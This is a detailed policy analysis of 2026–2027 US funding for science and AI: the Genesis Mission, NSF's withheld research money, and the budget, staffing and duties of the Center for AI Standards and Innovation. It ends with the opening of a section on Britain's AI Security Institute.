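President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Energy Department is to connect the supercomputers, data and experimental facilities of its 17 national laboratories into one AI platform, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, compared it to the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

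An executive order can't appropriate money, but Congress had already provided some. In December 2025 the department announced over $320 million in awards, funded by the July 2025 tax law and other appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The awards included the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data, and a consortium to build models for science. Gil presented this money as a first installment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy's top research priorities* (2025).

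The department also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to run the mission. Congress enacted no funding for the office in 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, but the department's other offices paid for AI research out of their own budgets. By the department's count, its AI spending rose to $889 million in 2026.

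In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, and the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in support from partners. The partners' figure should be treated the same way as cloud credits.

For 2027, the president requested $1.2 billion for the new office, mainly for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the money would come from funds that the 2021 infrastructure law had appropriated for other purposes and that the department had not yet committed.

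This money was already provided under the infrastructure law, but the laboratories would not otherwise have received it. If Congress agreed, they would get machines they would otherwise lack, and whatever the law was meant to fund would lose the money. The leftover balances can be used only once, but the supercomputers will need staff and electricity every year.

The request would also have cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion, almost as much as the $1.2 billion the new office would gain. Without that money, the department's AI total would fall by 13%, from $889 million to $769 million. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) also found no funding in the request for the American Science Cloud. The department's detailed budget includes the cloud in its existing scientific computing program, which would lose $12 million.

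The House Appropriations Committee left the $1.2 billion out of the bill it approved in April 2026, and its report did not mention the new office. The committee was willing to reuse infrastructure money elsewhere, since the same bill would move $2.7 billion of it to small nuclear reactors. The committee's summary also lists Genesis among the work it would support through the Office of Science, which would get $8.5 billion, about 3% more than in 2026. Genesis would receive regular funding this way, but the committee did not set aside a sum for it.

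### Whether the pilots proved demand

Starting a program before its full budget exists can be reasonable. Congress is unlikely to give hundreds of millions of dollars to an institution with no users. A small program can show that people want the service, and its managers can find problems while mistakes still do little harm. The NAIRR task force also suggested a pilot, but it wanted the pilot to run alongside the funded program, to get computing to researchers sooner.

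NSF says the pilot has demonstrated demand. It had connected more than 400 research teams by the autumn of 2025, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, and had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026. These figures are good evidence that the pilot works but weaker evidence of demand, because the number of projects served depends on how much computing was available. The number of applicants turned away, or the ratio of hours requested to hours available, would be more informative. Even those figures would overstate what researchers would pay for, since the service is free.

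The pilot probably helped secure the $30 million and the operating center, but full funding did not follow. I think cost is a likelier reason than doubts about demand. An average year of the task force's plan would cost as much as 5% of NSF's whole budget, which Congress was holding roughly flat. The pilot may have been the only version of the resource possible in those years.

It is too early to tell for Genesis. The department selected its first 278 projects in July 2026, three months after the House committee wrote its bill. Energy Secretary Chris Wright argued that the number of strong proposals pointed to "even greater opportunities for future investment" (The Quantum Insider, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The number of proposals is a better measure of demand than the number of projects served, although researchers facing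 cuts elsewhere will apply to whatever program is open.

The House appropriations committee wanted more detail on Genesis's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Two and a half years after the task force gave its estimate, the Senate appropriations committee had asked NSF for a briefing on what the full National AI Research Resource would require.

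## Money Congress voted that the National Science Foundation did not award in 2026

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, less than it had authorized. When the fiscal year ended on September 30, NSF still had more than $1 billion of its research money uncommitted.

NSF obligated $6.4 billion in research funds in 2026, down 23% from $8.3 billion in 2025, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). The number of awards fell from 8,647 to 6,218. AIP took these figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants.

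The number of awards had already fallen in 2025, from 10,937 in 2024, but for a different reason. NSF committed about the same amount of money in both years, and that amount did not fall until 2026. Briefly's summary of an analysis by *Science* reports that NSF cut the number of new continuing grants, which it funds in installments, from 2,600 to 1,100. When an agency commits the whole cost of a grant at the start, the same budget covers fewer grants.

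### How much NSF held back

AIP puts the amount at "more than $1 billion." The *New York Times* put it at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget, in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The highest figure, $1.7 billion, is the White House budget office's estimate of how much 2026 research money NSF would carry into 2027. The estimate is in an August apportionment, republished by OpenOMB as *Research and Related Activities*.

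| Estimate | Amount | What it measures | Share of research money committed, if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP, October | Over $1.0 billion | Money uncommitted at the end of the year | Under 85% |
| *New York Times*, October | $1.4 billion | Money that NSF withheld from research | 78% |
| Budget office, August | $1.7 billion | Forecast of the uncommitted balance on October 1 | 74% |

The last column shows shares of $6.48 billion. Congress appropriated $7.18 billion for the research account, but OpenOMB shows that $700 million of it moved out of the account's two-year portion. Much of that $700 million probably went to polar research, which has a separate fund with no expiry date.

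The budget office made its forecast before the year ended, so any awards NSF signed in the last weeks would have reduced the balance. Few of them came in late September, since NSF had made about 6,200 awards by September 17, nearly the final count, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). Awards in late August and early September could explain more of the difference. Definitions could also explain some of it, because the *Times* counted money that NSF "withheld", which may exclude the small balance NSF carries over in any year.

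A rough cross-check supports the higher figure. Congress approved $8.1 billion for NSF's eight research directorates, its main divisions, according to Science's *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. Subtracting the $6.4 billion that Grant Witness counted leaves $1.7 billion, the same as the higher figure. The exact match is partly luck, because Grant Witness may include grants from older money and miss some contracts. By this count, NSF committed 79% of that $8.1 billion in 2026. In 2025 it committed 99% of the money it lists for research and education, or $8.3 billion of $8.35 billion.

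Grant Witness's $6.4 billion total seems to include education grants, which Congress funds separately. It would therefore be a mistake to divide it by the $6.48 billion in the two-year research account and conclude that NSF had committed almost everything.

Even $1 billion is far above NSF's normal carryover. The White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), a chapter of the budget appendix, shows $142 million carried into fiscal 2025 and $48 million into 2026. The previous year's chapter shows $414 million carried into 2024. The next appendix should give the actual figure for 2026.

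### When a delay becomes a loss

Congress gives NSF two years to commit its research money. The 2026 appropriation stays available until September 30, 2027, so NSF did not have to return unawarded money to the Treasury when the first year ended and could still award it in the second.

The money would be lost if NSF had not committed it by that date, or if Congress canceled it first. The president could also propose a rescission in late August or September 2027, so that the appropriation expired before the 45-day limit on withholding ran out. Critics call this a pocket rescission. Congress might also vote NSF less money in future because of its large leftover balance.

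NSF could also avoid letting any money expire without ever making up the missing grants. In 2027 it could commit the $1.7 billion from 2026 first, then leave $1.7 billion of its 2027 money for 2028, and repeat this every year. Laboratories would still have missed $1.7 billion in grants. To make that up, NSF would have to commit a full year's appropriation and the carryover in the same year.

Leaving the money unawarded would at first reduce NSF's cash payments only slightly. In fiscal 2025 NSF paid out $779 million of that year's $6.58 billion in two-year research money, or 12%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances*. At that rate, holding back $1.7 billion would have lowered payments in 2026 by about $200 million. Most of the effect on laboratories will come in the following years, when they would have been spending the grants.

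### Whether NSF may hold the money back

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 bars agencies from deferring money over a policy preference, so NSF's explanation is important. Mike England, a spokesman for NSF, explained to the *New York Times* that it was keeping the money for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives", which confirms that NSF held back money on purpose.

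A defender could answer that Congress gave NSF two years to award the money, so using the second year is within the appropriation. Saving money for a competition that isn't ready yet can also be good management. NSF says it will spend the money, so the delay is not an attempt to cancel what Congress voted.

That defense would be stronger if NSF had lacked good proposals in 2026, but an internal memo told program officers to pull back award recommendations already in the queue, according to Widder (2026) in *IMHO*, a commentary on NSF's budget. If NSF set aside approved proposals to save money for a project the White House preferred, it was deferring spending for a policy reason, which is harder to defend than waiting for better proposals.

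In a recent precedent, NIH terminated over 1,800 grants in 2025 and for about six weeks published no notices of the meetings at which reviewers assess applications. GAO concluded that NIH's parent department had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 by withholding money, but a GAO opinion does not by itself force an agency to spend.

The budget office also targeted carryover in 2025, when it ordered a freeze on some funding at more than a dozen agencies. The freeze included NSF programs running on money left over from 2024, according to Scientific American's *White House Launches Another Assault on Science Funding*. CBPP (2025), a Washington think tank, described reports that the administration was considering asking Congress to defer $30 billion across the government.

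In 2026 the budget office at first released only part of NSF's research money. According to OpenOMB, it later raised the amount from $2.4 billion to $6.8 billion, but NSF could pay only salaries and legally required costs until ten business days after submitting a detailed spending plan. The office then replaced this restriction with a request for a plan within 15 days, and the next version of the funding schedule had no conditions.

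By the end of the year, the budget office had formally released the money, but NSF had not committed it. NSF may not have made that decision alone. *Nature* reported that the White House was behind the withholding, and an apportionment wouldn't record an informal White House instruction.

### Where the money is said to be going

NSF was holding back $1 billion for a White House project, according to Nature's *NSF set to issue lowest number of new grants in four decades* (2026). The project is the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its subjects include advanced materials and AI, according to Granted's *NSF Will Issue About 6,100 New Grants This Year* (2026), a software company's summary of *Nature*'s reporting. According to AIP's account of *Nature*'s reporting, the withholding was the main reason NSF planned to issue 46% fewer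 grants than its 2021–2024 average.

In June, *Science* had reported another possible use for the money. Its anonymous sources suspected that NSF was cutting research programs to pay for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative announced in May. NSF planned to give perhaps six teams up to $300 million each over six years to turn research into new products and industries. One of the initiative's subjects is AI for physical systems. X-Labs will use milestone contracts that fall outside the rules for ordinary NSF grants. Widder found no mention of the initiative in the 2026 appropriation.

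X-Labs alone probably can't explain the carryover. Spread over six years, $1.5 billion is $250 million a year, much less than any of the three estimates. For X-Labs to account for the carryover by itself, NSF would have to set aside nearly the whole cost in advance. That is possible because NSF has been committing more money up front, but *Nature*'s account fits the amount better. X-Labs may better explain how NSF divided its research budget than why it left so much uncommitted.

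NSF has not confirmed either destination. In his letter *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (2026), Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, described a broader change in which NSF would merge its calls for proposals, choose grants more deliberately as a portfolio, and use AI to speed up discovery. This could slow awards for a year, but Stone presents it as a way to improve research rather than an explanation for the unspent money.

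In August NSF also invited proposals for over $1.5 billion in foundational research, which is separate from the X-Labs money despite the identical figure. Researchers who applied in August would normally receive awards in the next fiscal year, so NSF could use some of its carryover to fund them. Part of the carryover would then reach ordinary research a year late.

### Whether the $5 billion AI pledge counts the same money

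In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NSF's share is therefore part of its appropriation, and adding the two together would count that share twice.

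It is less clear whether that share comes from the carryover. The White House did not divide the total by agency or year, and it described the agencies' contributions as including datasets and research facilities as well as awards. Some agencies gave their own figures, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026):

| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million | Not stated |
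| Defense Department | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Defense Department | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Next few years |

These items add up to about $1.85 billion, which leaves over $3 billion unexplained. That remainder is large enough to include NSF's entire carryover, but nothing published shows that it does. The largest item also depended on a 2027 appropriation that Congress had not yet passed.

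Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, said the Energy Department's first 278 Genesis awards would share the $5 billion. AIP's figures make this unlikely. The largest award is $60 million, about a fifth of the total for all 278, so the total is roughly $300 million.

At the same hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. He said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

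NSF has to pay for the $1.5 billion X-Labs program, the $1.5 billion in August calls and its part of the $5 billion pledge out of its yearly appropriations. Adding all three amounts to its $8.75 billion appropriation gives $16.75 billion, which overstates NSF's money for 2026. Until NSF publishes a breakdown, analysts should count only the appropriation for that year.

### The technology directorate grew and computing shrank

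Congress appropriated $7,176.5 million for NSF's research account in both 2024 and 2026, so comparing the two years shows how the agency changed its priorities. Widder compared the 2024 budget with NSF's current plan for 2026. Under the plan, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which runs X-Labs, rises from $618 million to $901 million, or 46%. The six older research directorates, including computing, lose a combined $860 million, or 16%.

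The technology directorate's gain of $283 million accounts for about a third of that loss. Most of the rest went to polar programs, support costs and a budget line for work that crosses directorates. These are planned budgets, so they don't show how much each directorate awarded. Some of the technology directorate's $901 million may be in the carryover, particularly if NSF is saving it for X-Labs.

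To prevent large shifts in funding, Congress directed that no directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, according to Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds of science program budgets*. NSF's plan put all six older directorates below that floor. Computing therefore lost more than 5%, though probably less than the social sciences (40%) or biology (27%).

A smaller computing budget doesn't necessarily mean less money for AI. In July, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced new AI initiatives as part of the Genesis Mission. In August, NSF announced regional hubs to give researchers and students computing power for AI. NSF seems to be moving money from grants on subjects researchers choose to programs on subjects the government chooses. Research on testing AI systems could lose funding if it fits none of the government's subjects. NSF tracks AI spending across its directorates, so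 its next budget request should show whether the total rose or fell.

### Why the health institutes spent their money

NIH had an even slower start to fiscal 2026 and still committed its whole budget for outside research, about $34 billion, according to AIP. Halfway through the year, it had spent only 15% of its $38 billion for grants and contracts, according to *What is "Slow Spending?"*, a guide from the university association AAU. By June 30 it had committed half of its money for outside research, according to AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026), and it committed the other half in the last three months of the fiscal year.

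NIH's recovery weakens the argument that NSF simply ran out of time. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) attributes NSF's slow start to a 43-day government shutdown and the late release of its budget. But NSF's award office was still finalizing grants in ten days on average, so NSF could probably have caught up too. The office delayed 33 proposals linked to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale for an average of 91 days, but these can explain only a small part of the drop of more than 2,400 awards.

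Noam Ross, a co-founder of Grant Witness, told AIP that the difference between agencies showed why restraints and directions in appropriations bills matter. On this view, NIH spent its money because Congress had set tighter conditions. This is plausible, but Congress also gave NSF a specific direction, the 5% floor, and NSF's plan ignored it. A direction is of limited use if an agency can ignore it without losing anything. Directions are also weaker when Congress puts them in an accompanying statement, which usually isn't binding, instead of in the law itself.

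A simpler explanation may be that most of NIH's money is available for only one year, so anything uncommitted on September 30 would have been lost, while NSF could commit its money later. GAO's finding against NIH's parent department may have added pressure. *Nature* had also identified a White House project waiting for NSF's money.

One year at two agencies is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Other agencies were also behind. According to Quinn, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which is in the same department as NIH, was far short of its previous year's pace in mid-September. If NSF's money expired after one year, the agency would be under more pressure to sign grants, but after a long shutdown it could also rush awards or lose money it had meant to spend.

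Experts told Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, that even at NIH the steady total hid deeper disruption. By the middle of the year, NIH had awarded 70% fewer new research grants than usual, according to AAU. A laboratory that received its grant in September instead of March still had to pay its staff in the meantime.

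## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a growing mandate on a small budget

NSF had more money in 2026 than it chose to commit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has a far smaller budget than NSF and a growing list of tasks. According to the House Science Committee (2026), it tests the most advanced American and foreign AI models and serves as a hub of technical expertise.

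The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its budget use the second name.

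### Budget and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also got a $10 million loan over 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mainly helps agencies replace old computer systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of the loan to that year's appropriation.

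| Fiscal year | From Congress ($ million) | From the loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2026 | Up to 10 | 5 | Up to 15 |
| 2027, request | 27 | 0 | 27 |

The $15 million overstates CAISI's regular funding. The loan was a one-time sum, and any part NIST has to repay will come out of a later budget. The loan was also meant mainly to help federal agencies evaluate AI models and adopt them securely, a narrower purpose than CAISI's current work. IFP counts the loan anyway because the work overlaps.

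NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the General Services Administration, which manages the fund, transferred $4.3 million to NIST in 2025 for "IT modernization". This is probably part of CAISI's loan. If so, less than half of the $10 million had arrived by the end of that year.

NIST reports spending and staff for its AI work as a whole, of which CAISI is a part. Staff are in full-time equivalents.

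| Fiscal year | Appropriated ($ million) | Committed | Committed / appropriated | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 51.0 | 38.2 | 75% | 67 |
| 2026, plan | 56.0 | 70.0 | 125% | 82 |
| 2027, request | 73.0 | 73.0 | 100% | 111 |

In 2025 NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted, but committed 97% of its money for quantum science and 98% for biotechnology. More of the leftover AI money was probably meant for contracts, grants or equipment than for staff. NIST's AI programs had 67 full-time equivalents for 81 positions, or 83%, the same share as its laboratory programs overall, so slow hiring probably wasn't the main reason the money went uncommitted.

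The 125% for 2026 is possible because NIST planned to use money carried over from earlier years. If it kept to the plan, it committed about as much over the two years as Congress appropriated, and the 2025 shortfall was only a delay. The 2025 figures are also less reliable than they look, because NIST created these budget categories for its 2027 request and sorted the earlier spending into them afterward. The total covers all of NIST's AI work, so it doesn't show how much of its own share CAISI committed.

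CAISI is small by international standards. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports that the British AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

### What "no less than" and "up to" guarantee

For fiscal 2026, Congress provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science. It specified that "up to $10,000,000" is to expand those efforts through CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both figures from the explanatory statement accompanying the act.

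NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, but this minimum applies to the whole agency and doesn't guarantee funding for any one office. NIST may spend "up to" $10 million through CAISI, but it isn't required to spend anything there.

| NIST's AI spending ($ million) | Part spent through CAISI | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | Yes |
| 55 | 0 | Yes |
| 70 | 10 | Yes |
| 54 | 10 | No, it is below the floor |
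| 55 | 20 | Doubtful, it is above the ceiling |

The last case is doubtful only because the ceiling applies to money for expanding NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. NIST could argue that its ordinary AI money doesn't count toward the ceiling, even if CAISI spends it.

Congress told agencies to follow the explanatory statement and barred them from cutting the programs listed there without the appropriations committees' approval, according to Federal Budget IQ. But an agency can spend less than an "up to" amount and still comply with the statement. CAISI's share therefore depends on NIST's spending plan, which was due within 45 days of the act. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the executive branch also reviews that plan.

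Some reports confused CAISI's funding with money for other research. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), an article on the website of the grant-software company Granted, called the $55 million CAISI's operating budget and its largest allocation in history. That is at least five and a half times what Congress allowed for CAISI. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), published on the same website the same day, correctly separated $10 million for CAISI from $45 million for other research. But it listed the AI Safety Institute's work under the $45 million, even though that institute had become CAISI.

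A subtler version of the error is to treat the $10 million ceiling as a fixed amount. In an April letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its cosigners described the money as "allocated" to CAISI (ARI 2026), and FedScoop wrote that CAISI "received" it. NIST's figure of $11 million for CAISI suggests that the center got roughly the full amount, so this reading was probably harmless in 2026. It would be more misleading in a year when NIST's leaders wanted to shrink the center.

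### The 2027 request and the stopgap law

For 2027, President Trump requested $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million. It was the only program increase in a NIST budget that would otherwise have shrunk. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of new American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

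In a June presentation, Gates and Szakal of NIST's budget office gave a slightly different total, showing CAISI rising from $11 million to $28 million. The difference probably comes from a $0.9 million inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The adjustment brings the AI budget's growth to $17 million, all of which the presentation attributes to CAISI, while the budget submission attributes $16.05 million to it. House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a paper prepared for a July hearing, also gives $27 million, which is the safer figure.

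The increase would pay for 34 new positions. Because hiring takes time, NIST expected these to amount to only 25 full-time staff in the first year. Salaries and benefits would cost $5.1 million, about a third of the increase, and most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment, communications and other services.

In May the House Appropriations Committee reported H.R. 8845 (2026), which would give NIST's laboratories almost as much as the president requested, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST in general terms. Neither bill's total for NIST determines CAISI's share. NIST could fund the whole CAISI increase from the House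 total by cutting other laboratories, as the president proposed. But if the final explanatory statement repeats the 2026 ceiling, a larger NIST budget would not necessarily help CAISI.

Agencies are funded by a continuing resolution that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. At last year's rate, CAISI can spend about $2.0 million in the 72 days from October 1 to December 11. At the requested rate, it could have spent $5.3 million.

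The stopgap also came just as the two years of loan money ended. Unless CAISI has some of the loan left, its annual funding has fallen by a third, from about $15 million to $10 million. The president's budget would have nearly doubled it over the same months. If Congress again passes a full-year continuing resolution, as it did for 2025, CAISI's funding could stay at $10 million until October 2027.

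### Duties added in 2026

Most of CAISI's tasks come from the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. Cummings counts 17 of them. CAISI and the administration added more in 2026, and a draft bill would add others.

| Date | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February | Help develop security and identity standards for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf | CAISI launched the initiative |
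| By May | Test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft under agreements with the companies | Commerce removed the agreements from its website; testing continues |
| June | Assess Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the administration decided whether to restrict them | Completed |
| From August | Take part in the government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models | White House has not published the framework |
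| Fiscal 2027 | Evaluate more models, and do it faster | Depends on the 2027 appropriation |
| If Congress passes the June draft | License private auditors of AI companies and collect reports of safety incidents | Not in force |

According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic models in June, days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. The president's advisers and cabinet members made that decision largely without CAISI. Transformer reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The White House finalized the resulting framework in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't estimate how much work the framework gives CAISI.

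### What the tasks would cost

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan, and that a minimal but still useful version would need $26 million. The minimal version could run basic tests for biological and cyber risks and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies.

IFP's estimate starts with the number of people each task requires, which IFP chose after talking to organizations that evaluate AI and looking at staffing at similar institutes, including the British one. It budgets about $350,000 a year per person, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. It then adds 10% for other overhead, and on top of that 10% for contracts and 8% for computing.

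IFP gives a cost for each of four groups of tasks. If those are staff costs, IFP's rates imply roughly the following budget, with support staff making up the remainder.

| Item | $ million | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards | 10.2 | 29 |
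| Leadership and support staff | 12.7 | 36 |
| Other overhead (10% of the rows above) | 6.5 | |
| Contracts and grants (10% of the rows above) | 7.1 | |
| Computing (8% of the same base) | 5.7 | |
| Total | 84.0 | About 185 |

The support row is probably too high. It implies one support worker for every four specialists, whereas IFP describes one for every six to ten, so the row may include some other cost.

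With the additions, each employee costs about $454,000 a year. NIST's own request works out to $472,000 per new position, so IFP's cost per person looks reasonable. The total therefore depends mainly on how many people CAISI needs (about 185 for the full version and 57 for the minimal one), which is the least certain part of the estimate.

IFP judged how many people each task would need, using the staffing of similar institutes as a guide, so its observation that $84 million is on par with their budgets is weak confirmation. IFP also has a stake in the answer, since it signed the April letter asking Congress for more money. The AI Action Plan only recommends these tasks, so an administration could legally drop several of them, and CAISI would then need fewer people.

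Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. IFP expects a test to last many years before it needs a major update, which would let CAISI move staff to other work. But tests of AI capabilities have often become too easy within a year or two, so CAISI may have to keep rebuilding them. IFP also wrote the estimate before the White House finalized its testing framework.

The computing figure is rough because it is a percentage of the other costs. A better estimate would multiply the number of models by the number of tests and the cost of each run. IFP points out that evaluators have to experiment with different setups to find out what a model can really do, which adds runs. But doubling the computing budget would raise the total to only about $90 million, so the computing figure would have to be off by several times to matter as much as the staffing numbers.

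IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it gave the center the same share of its government budget as Britain gives its institute. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same regardless of the country's size.

| Funding level | $ million a year | Share of the $84 million estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to 10 | 12% |
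| 2026 with half the loan | Up to 15 | 18% |
| IFP's minimal version | 26 | 31% |
| 2027 request | 27 | 32% |

The request would fund roughly the minimal version. The administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that IFP describes as a large jump in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help.

CAISI could also get money from sources other than Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can decide how to spend about 70% of its main research account, although the 2026 ceiling might limit how much of that they could send to CAISI. Commerce could also use a departmental fund for one-time expenses. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them, but IFP considers such arrangements too small and piecemeal to support even the minimal version.

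### The draft that would authorize $100 million

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill that would establish CAISI in law. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times its recent appropriation and more than IFP's estimate, but the draft would also give CAISI 27 duties. One of the largest would be licensing the private organizations that audit AI companies and reviewing their findings.

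Like the science budgets in the CHIPS and Science Act, the $100 million would be only an authorization. The draft's fees could be more dependable, because CAISI could charge the auditors and the largest AI developers for the cost of its work under the act and spend the proceeds without a further vote. But it would first have to set the fees through a formal rulemaking, which would take time, and the section creating CAISI would expire three years after the act became law.

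Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the draft by July. Transformer reported that most Democrats did not support it because it would override state AI laws, which left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

CAISI's part of the draft has advanced further as a separate bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The committee approved it unanimously on June 25, but the bill would authorize only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who sponsored it, called that amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman also favored a higher figure.

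Transformer attributes the $20 million to a House rule that stops new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte gave a different reason at the meeting. He said nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed, but lawmakers should have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. In July he told Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the right amount was probably close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more money but didn't name a figure.

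The bill would authorize $7 million less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027, though Congress could still appropriate the full amount. The bill's main benefit would be permanence. No law establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could close or reorganize it more easily than an office that Congress had created. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

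### Limits on hiring and publishing

More money would not remove every obstacle to CAISI's work. Kratsios told the House committee that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies. NIST planned to pay $143,913 or $169,279 for nearly all the new technical posts in its 2027 request, well below the $195,200 in IFP's estimate. The June draft would let the commerce secretary offer salaries as high as the vice president's and remove NIST's limit of 15 appointments under one special hiring authority.

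CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, according to Transformer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been told to report informally to a White House office. If NIST pays for staff whom the White House directs, CAISI's budget is a weaker measure of how much independent testing the government can do.

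In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, ABC News still described the center as having stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

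In its 2027 request, NIST had promised to measure the results of the extra $16 million by counting published evaluations. It expected eight reports in 2027 with the money and four without it.

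## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI. It tests advanced models before and after companies release them and researches ways to make them safer. It grew out of a taskforce for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million in April 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented the new body to Parliament that November in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Kyle (2025), then Labour's science secretary, announced its present name in February 2025.

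People usually quote one of four figures for its funding.

| Date | Figure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Announcement for the taskforce |
| June 2025 | £240 million | Several years' money from the Spending Review |
| Before the 2026 reorganization | £66 million a year | Funding listed on the institute's website |
| October 24, 2026 | £120 million extra | Announcement ahead of the Budget |

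These figures show that three governments in a row promised the institute increasing sums of money. None of them is outturn, so they do not show how much the institute spent in any year.

### Whether £66 million a year and £240 million agree

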